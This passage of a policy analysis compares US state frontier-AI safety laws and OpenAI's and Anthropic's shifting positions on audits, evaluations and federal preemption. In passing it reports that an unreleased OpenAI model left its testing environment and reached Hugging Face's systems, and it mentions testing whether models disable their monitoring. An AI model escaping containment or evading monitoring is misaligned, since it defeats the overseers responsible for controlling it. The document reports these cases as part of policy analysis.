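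The bill's texts contradict all three accounts. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the second, numbered 6953-A, both contain the audit provision. The third, 6953-B, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not. The 2026 amendment names 6953-B as the version it replaces, so that is the version Hochul signed. Kilpatrick's note cites 6953-A, which explains its mistake.

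MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that the final Act does not require audits. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose in its transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could apparently satisfy both rules by truthfully reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

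The audit requirement was gone by June 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before Hochul negotiated her amendments, so pressure to match California's law cannot explain the removal. That pressure does help explain why the ban on risky releases was dropped.

### How New York came to match California

After the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had not taken a position on the bill, but that it seemed too broad and its fines could endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. The text mostly supports Gounardes, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Clark had a point about start-ups that had spent that much of their investors' money on training but had hardly any sales.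 The amended version gives such firms only its lighter duties.

Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The ban on releases fits that description because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. That was a reason to add a definition, but the amendment dropped the ban altogether. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

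Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York's amended law "closely tracks" California's. But the amended law keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also adds disclosure statements, which Illinois later copied, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge developers for its costs.

In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which the sponsors resisted. It is harder to establish how much of that pressure came from OpenAI. The company lobbied in New York that year, and its letter to Newsom had called for state rules to match wider standards. When Hochul signed the Act, Lehane welcomed the alignment of the two states as a step in the right direction, but repeated that OpenAI preferred a federal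 standard. This shows that OpenAI wanted the outcome, but not that it caused it. Anthropic also welcomed the law and said that action by two large states should encourage Congress.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The main change was in the bills, so a company could oppose SB 1047 and support SB 315 without changing its views. SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for the quality of their precautions. SB 315 requires them to publish their precautions, follow them and pay someone to check that they do.

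In 2024, Amodei worried about state rules for auditors and about auditors judging "reasonable care". The Illinois clause has neither, which largely explains Anthropic's position on audits. Trade groups, however, attacked the Illinois audit because no standards exist for it. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write such standards. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 on standards for audits and independent assessments.

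Milder bills explain less of OpenAI's change in position. SB 53 was already mild in August 2025. It relied on disclosure, its audits were more than four years away, and it did not require California to test models. OpenAI still wanted a way around it. Nine months later, the company endorsed an Illinois bill with nearly the same rules and an earlier audit. By then, California and New York had passed their laws, and OpenAI's lobbying had changed with the politics.

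That is a defensible reason to change course, and OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules. But the company has reversed its view of the states' role. In 2024, Kwon cited President Biden's executive order on AI and bills in Congress as evidence that the federal government was already addressing the issue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress did not pass a frontier safety law. Kwon had also argued that frontier models should be regulated federally because they are a matter of national security, and Congress's failure to act does not weaken that argument. By 2026, Lehane had kept only part of it, the view that states should not test models themselves.

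OpenAI also changed the precedents it cited. Kwon wrote that AI should follow the example of the telephone and the internet, which he described as mainly federal responsibilities. Lehane later cited data privacy, an internet issue that the industry had settled state by state, as the model for reverse federalism.

Anthropic's position has changed less than OpenAI's. From 2024 through 2026, it preferred federal rules, doubted that Congress would act in time, and wanted companies to write their own safety plans. Its biggest change was on enforcement before any harm occurs. In 2024 it wanted the state to do little more than make sure companies were honest until harm occurred. By July 2026 it wanted governments to eventually have the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

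Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that stricter, more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and that serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three. Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic considered too powerful to release, arrived within that period. More capable models are a credible explanation for Anthropic's shift, because the company had given that reason in advance. Amodei also expected prescriptive rules to become suitable once best practices were better established. That part of his forecast has held up less well, because people who work on AI audits say they still lack settled methods.

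OpenAI's position may also have begun to change because models became more capable, though too late to explain its support for SB 315. Goryachev writes that on August 22, 2026, the company asked California to add stronger cybersecurity rules and monitoring of models during training to SB 53. The month before, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that account is right, OpenAI wanted to strengthen a law that it had tried to satisfy a year earlier by signing a different agreement.

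Anthropic has also retreated from an earlier position, though this has drawn less attention. Amodei warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare "very weak" safety practices and risk only public disapproval. He proposed a stronger incentive, such as more liability for catastrophes. Anthropic has since endorsed two laws, in California and Illinois, that do not change liability for catastrophes. The Illinois law's audit does little to address the weak commitments Amodei warned about.

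## Whether other states should copy Illinois or go further

OpenAI and Anthropic split over state AI laws less than three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315. On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed stricter rules that would require outsiders to assess the largest developers' models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. Anthropic supports the rules, while OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead.

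### The Massachusetts proposal

The AI rules are a small part of an economic development bill that would let the state borrow $575.4 million. Senators approved the bill just after midnight and also used it to change a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The AI text has the same title as California's law and mostly follows it closely. The version that went to the Massachusetts Senate floor, *Senate No. 3178*, did not require audits. An amendment dated July 23, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added a yearly compliance audit and the more frequent independent evaluations. Massachusetts senators seem to have had about one day with this amendment before voting, compared with the ten days Illinois senators had between the first AI text of SB 315 and their vote.

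The compliance audit is nearly the same as Illinois's. The evaluation is a separate duty. For each type of catastrophic risk, the evaluator must judge how dangerous the developer's models are, considering what the models can do, how a disaster might happen, and how good the safeguards are. The evaluator must also assess whether the models can automate AI research and whether that makes the other risks worse or harder to monitor.

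The developer would also have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal model much more capable than those. The report would have to contain enough evidence for "a reasonable person" to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The evaluator would then review the report, including whether its method is rigorous and whether the redactions hide anything important, and state which claims it disputes. METR's October review of Anthropic did much of this, but Anthropic could have vetoed it.

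| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and make its disclosures? | How dangerous are the company's models? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Includes the most capable models |
| Questions to the company | Not mentioned | The company must give reasonable answers |
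| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2027 |

A developer must hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report and must have an evaluation at least every 120 days. A company that published a risk report every 180 days would therefore need an extra evaluation between reports, or about four a year, while one that published every 120 days could manage with about three.

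An evaluation would make the most difference at a company with a weak framework. In the earlier example, a developer's model completed nine of the ten stages of a simulated attack on a power company. An Illinois auditor would have to pass that developer because its threshold was ten stages, while a Massachusetts evaluator would have to assess the danger directly and could write that the threshold was too high.

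The company would not have to act on a bad report. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. But customers and investors would read the report, and a company that released a model after an evaluator had publicly called it dangerous would struggle to argue in a negligence case that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could also check the report against the company's own statements, because the bill prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

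Massachusetts would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights would count, whereas Illinois requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. But developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in Illinois.

The text needs some repairs. Its penalty clause predates the amendment and mentions neither audits nor evaluations. The attorney general could probably still seek a fine if no evaluation appeared, because the bill penalizes a developer that fails to publish a required document. But the evaluator publishes the evaluation, so a developer could dispute that reading. The dates also conflict. Evaluations would start in January 2027, but developers would have 180 days after the law took effect to publish their first risk report, so the first evaluators might have no report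 to review.

### Why Anthropic supports it

Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project also support it. Scott Wisor of Secure AI said his group had written to the legislators negotiating the final text.

Anthropic wants each state to add to the previous state's requirements, and Massachusetts would do so. The evaluations also address Dario Amodei's 2024 warning to Newsom about weak safety practices, because an evaluator can publicly call a company's promises inadequate.

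Amodei was also worried then about auditors judging "reasonable care", and Massachusetts would ask evaluators to make judgments that are at least as difficult. But a developer that hired a qualified evaluator would have complied with the Massachusetts bill even if the report was terrible, whereas a company that failed to take reasonable care would have violated California's SB 1047. Anthropic can therefore support the Massachusetts bill without abandoning its objection to SB 1047, though it plainly trusts outside evaluators more than it did two years ago.

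Commercial interest could also explain Anthropic's support. The company already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them, so the law would probably require less new work from Anthropic than from its competitors.

But Anthropic would lose some control under the Massachusetts bill. It could have vetoed or redacted METR's critical review in October and chose not to. Under the bill, it could not veto a review, and could redact only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. These grounds are broad, and Anthropic could probably still have redacted much of the evidence it removed from METR's later study of AI research. On balance, a company that cared only about its image would have been better off keeping the voluntary arrangement.

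### Why OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois

On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, asking them to consider a requirement like Illinois's yearly audit. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a news report. OpenAI warned that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result", and said afterward that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments.

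Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy and partnerships, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks that the brake lights and windshield wipers work. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He told Ryan that differences between states just create confusion and don't improve safety.

Fowler's comparison fairly represents how much deeper the evaluations go. But it makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because the state decides what a car inspection covers, while each AI developer writes most of the list that its auditor checks. It also makes the evaluations sound more disruptive than they would be. Dismantling an engine takes the car off the road, but an evaluator can test one copy of a model while customers keep using the others.

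OpenAI's objection to this bill is consistent with what Lehane argued nine days before the Senate voted, that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. The August letters suggest that this position also rules out state laws that make developers hire private experts, at least when the experts have to assess the models themselves every few months.

His argument that testing for weapons risks requires secret information also applies to private evaluators, but it matters less for other risks the evaluations would cover. For example, an evaluator does not need classified files to test whether a model tries to disable its monitoring.

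The argument about confusion is weaker. Massachusetts took most of its audit clause from Illinois, so an audit that met Massachusetts's stricter independence rules could probably satisfy both states. The evaluations would add work but would not conflict with Illinois's requirements. Developers would still know what they had to do, so OpenAI's real objection is to the extra work.

### Whether the evaluations would delay defensive models

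OpenAI told Ryan that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks that worry legislators. Such a model can help a hospital or a power company find and fix software flaws, and delaying its release gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. This would be a strong objection if the bill made developers wait for an evaluation before each release.

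The bill ties evaluations to the calendar and to the risk reports, not to releases. Suppose a developer's last evaluation ended on February 10, and on March 1 it finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. It can give the model to hospitals that day, as long as it publishes the transparency report that California already requires. The next evaluation would be due by June 10, more than three months after the release.

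The evaluations could still delay releases indirectly. The people who answer an evaluator's questions often also prepare models for release, and three or four evaluations a year would take a good deal of their time. A cautious company might also hold a model back until the evaluator had seen it, to avoid a damaging report just after the launch. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long these delays would be.

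Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. If each evaluation cost $5 million, the rough estimate given earlier for an Illinois audit, four a year would cost $20 million. Anthropic takes in that much in less than four hours at the revenue rate it reported in May.

OpenAI's federal proposal might delay releases more. Lehane wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to shift toward "preventing harm before it occurs". Testing that prevents harm usually has to happen before release. Lehane hopes a consistent federal process would be fast, and federal testers may well work faster than private ones who are new to the job. But the concern that defenders will have to wait for new systems applies at least as much to testing before release as to reviews on a fixed schedule.

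A supporter of the bill has more reason to worry about the opposite problem. In the example above, people could have been using a dangerous model for over three months before an outsider had to look at it. The amendment reduces this gap but does not close it. It gives evaluators access to the developer's most capable models, so they might examine some models while those are still internal.

### Google's objection about standards

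Google, which has said almost nothing in public about SB 315, also opposes the Massachusetts rules. It objects that no standards exist for testing the models, so both the results and compliance would be uncertain.

The point about results is a good one, and stronger than the trade groups' similar objection in Illinois, because a Massachusetts evaluator would have to decide how to measure danger. Two competent evaluators might test the same model and disagree about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

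The amendment only partly deals with this. It requires the attorney general to publish standards for who may be an evaluator, explore licensing evaluators, and fund new evaluation groups. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on the quality of their work. None of this sets a standard for the tests, and the plan would not be due until a year after the law took effect. By then, developers might already have gone through three or four evaluations.

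Google's worry about compliance is less convincing, since a developer's legal duty is to have the evaluation done, not to get a particular result. Disagreement between evaluators could be useful, because it would show readers more about how uncertain the science is than a company's report on itself does.

A shortage of evaluators might be the larger practical problem. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each needed three or four evaluations a year, evaluators would have to produce 15 to 20 reports a year on very complicated software. Developers could help by dividing the work among several specialists, but a January 2027 start still looks too early. A legislature that wanted to keep the evaluations could start by requiring them yearly or by covering only one or two kinds of risk.

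### The bill in the conference committee

The House voted 148–2 on July 8 to pass its version of the economic development bill, which has no rules on frontier AI. Because the two versions differ, three members of each chamber have been negotiating a single text since July 30. Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, is one of the negotiators, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

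At an Axios event in October, on a stage that displayed Anthropic's logo, Finegold said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Governor Maura Healey, who would have to agree to the rules, did not include them in her original proposal. She is also trying to attract AI companies and keep start-up founders from leaving the state.

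In early December the committee still had no agreement. The legislative term ends on January 5, 2027, and any bill that has not reached Healey by then expires. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that in November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. Twelve were left by December 3. Aaron Michlewitz, the lead House negotiator on this bill, said some might not get done, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

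The AI rules could therefore fail because of a disagreement over borrowing or tax rebates. Negotiators could also keep the yearly audit but drop the evaluations. Massachusetts would then have roughly the law that OpenAI asked for in August, and Anthropic would get little beyond what is in Illinois's law.

### California's rules for auditors

While OpenAI was asking Massachusetts not to go beyond Illinois, it supported California in doing something neither Illinois nor New York had done. Lehane endorsed four California bills in September. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9. OpenAI announced its support for both the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The announcement came too late to help them pass, though the company may have lobbied for them earlier.

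SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Those audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so they are much closer to the Illinois audit than to the Massachusetts evaluation.

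Neither of California's two new AI laws requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The headline of de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* is more accurate, noting that they do not audit a single model yet. California has set rules for AI auditors, but its frontier law does not require anyone to hire them.

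Illinois has the opposite problem: it requires audits but doesn't specify who may accredit the auditors. The two states' laws could complement each other. But the Illinois audits start in 2028 and the California registry may not open until a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to work without it.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so signing these bills was a modest change of direction. When he signed them, he also asked for "robust, national regulations". The bills fit Anthropic's general wish for outside checks, but that isn't an endorsement, and neither StateScoop nor Xinhua reported a position from the company on either bill.

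It is less clear whether the two California bills fit OpenAI's case for uniformity. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, saying that California would set up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI had made nearly the same complaint about Massachusetts three weeks earlier.

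OpenAI could answer that the California laws regulate auditors and don't change developers' duties. The laws might also make audits more uniform, as OpenAI wants, if other states accept the registry. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on states cooperating, because an auditor that qualified in Illinois but not in California would create the duplication OpenAI fears.

The distinction does not cover everything OpenAI asked for. If Goryachev's account is right, the cybersecurity and monitoring rules that the company wanted California to add to SB 53 would give developers duties that Illinois and New York do not impose. OpenAI proposed them within days of telling Massachusetts to stay in line with Illinois. It may have hoped that other states would follow California, but in that case it objects mainly to what Massachusetts wants to do, not just to a state going first.

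California may go further as well. The proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 7, 2026). The auditor provision resembles Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic.

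### Two plans for Congress

Both companies say they prefer a federal law, and both published plans for one in June 2026. They disagree about what should happen to state laws.

OpenAI's blueprint would create one federal framework for frontier safety that overrides state laws on the same risks. As Lehane outlined in July, the federal government would lead testing of the most advanced models through a stronger CAISI, the federal center for AI standards. Developers would have to accept independent audits, report incidents, meet strong security standards and protect whistleblowers. States would still make policy on matters such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education.

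Anthropic's framework would let states regulate until federal rules are at least as strong as the states' own. The company therefore accepts that federal law may one day replace the Illinois audit, but only with something equally demanding.

Suppose Congress passed a bill that required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but required no audits and barred states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI would get the single standard it wants without the audits it calls essential, and would have to decide which it wanted more. The bill would fail Anthropic's condition because it would end the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

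If the federal law also required a yearly audit like Illinois's, it would probably satisfy both companies, as long as Illinois remained the strictest state. If Massachusetts had enacted its evaluation requirement by then, the federal law would have to include that too to meet Anthropic's condition. Each new state requirement could become part of the minimum for a federal deal, which gives OpenAI another reason to oppose the Massachusetts bill, though OpenAI has not cited it.

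Anthropic's condition is also hard to apply. A federal law might provide for expert testing of models, which no state requires, but give developers 30 days to report incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. Whether that law is "at least as strong" depends on how much weight the person judging it gives each provision. A company that disliked the law could point to any provision weaker than some state's and argue that the law fails the condition.

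On paper, OpenAI's plan is in some ways more ambitious than the Massachusetts bill, because it would have government experts test the models. The companies disagree mostly about what to do until Congress acts. If Congress passed a strong law next year, this disagreement would hardly matter. If Congress took five years, following OpenAI's advice would leave the country without a law requiring outsiders to assess how dangerous these models are until then. Anthropic's approach also has a drawback, because developers might spend those years meeting state requirements that Congress later replaced. Given the size of the risks, going years without required outside assessments seems worse than wasting some of the developers' work.

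### When Illinois would accept federal rules

The Illinois Act lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the state agency finds the federal rules strict enough. Those rules must include independent audits as rigorous as the ones Illinois requires.

A federal law requiring a yearly audit that covered only companies' safety frameworks would fall short, because the federal audits must also cover incident reporting.

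This is a more careful version of what OpenAI proposed to California in August 2025, because it depends on what the federal rules require rather than on whether a company has signed an agreement.

The Massachusetts draft is narrower and resembles New York's law on this point. A federal rule could replace only the duties on incidents, and a developer that broke the federal rule would also violate state law. Developers would still have to complete the state's audits and evaluations even if Congress required something similar, unless Congress preempted the state law. OpenAI's complaint about duplication is strongest here. The Massachusetts negotiators could address this complaint by copying the Illinois clause and adding evaluations to what a federal substitute must include.

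None of these clauses can stop Congress from preempting state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress could end the Illinois audit whatever the state's agency thought of the federal replacement. But the Illinois clause gives Congress a way to create a single standard without a fight over preemption. If Congress passed a law with strong enough audits, Illinois could accept them in place of its own. That is close to Anthropic's position on federal law.

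### Whether SB 315 made preemption more expensive

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that stronger state laws increase what Congress must offer in return for preemption. When no state regulated frontier models, a federal transparency law would have given safety campaigners something new. By July 2026, three large states already required transparency, and the biggest developers had to publish their frameworks whatever Congress did. A federal law that required only transparency and blocked state rules would now give campaigners almost nothing new and would remove Illinois's audit requirement.

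CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around writing and publishing safety frameworks. If that is what people agree on, campaigners already have it, and the parts still worth bargaining over are audits and evaluations.

Preemption was already failing and would have been difficult even without Illinois's audit requirement, so SB 315 does not deserve all the credit. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, after governors, attorneys general and state legislators opposed it. A later attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill also failed. PYMNTS reports that legislators increasingly see fighting the AI industry as an advantage in elections.

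Stricter state laws may also make the industry push harder for federal preemption. A developer might tolerate one audit a year in Illinois, but three or four evaluations in Massachusetts, new security duties in California and other requirements in Michigan, which has its own bill, would give it more reason to make concessions for a federal deal. Campaigners can't be sure whether the companies would then offer Congress better terms or try to elect people who would preempt state laws without asking the companies for anything in return.

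The first seems more likely so far. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state laws, and by September 2026 it was asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. State laws are probably one reason for that change, along with more capable models and public opinion. Preemption now requires larger concessions than it did, and Illinois contributed to that, but we can only guess how much.

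### Where the federal bills stand

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, though members of both parties in both chambers had proposed one. The proposal that attracted the most attention came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Lehane called their work "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reports that some Democrats and advocacy groups said the bill would fail to rein in AI companies. Obernolte had earlier offered federal transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. A deal on those terms could displace the rules that Trahan's state was still negotiating.

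The other discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license auditors, doing nationally what California has begun to do with its registry.

Time is short for all of these proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its members will have to reintroduce any bill they have not passed by then. The Massachusetts legislature's term ends two days later.
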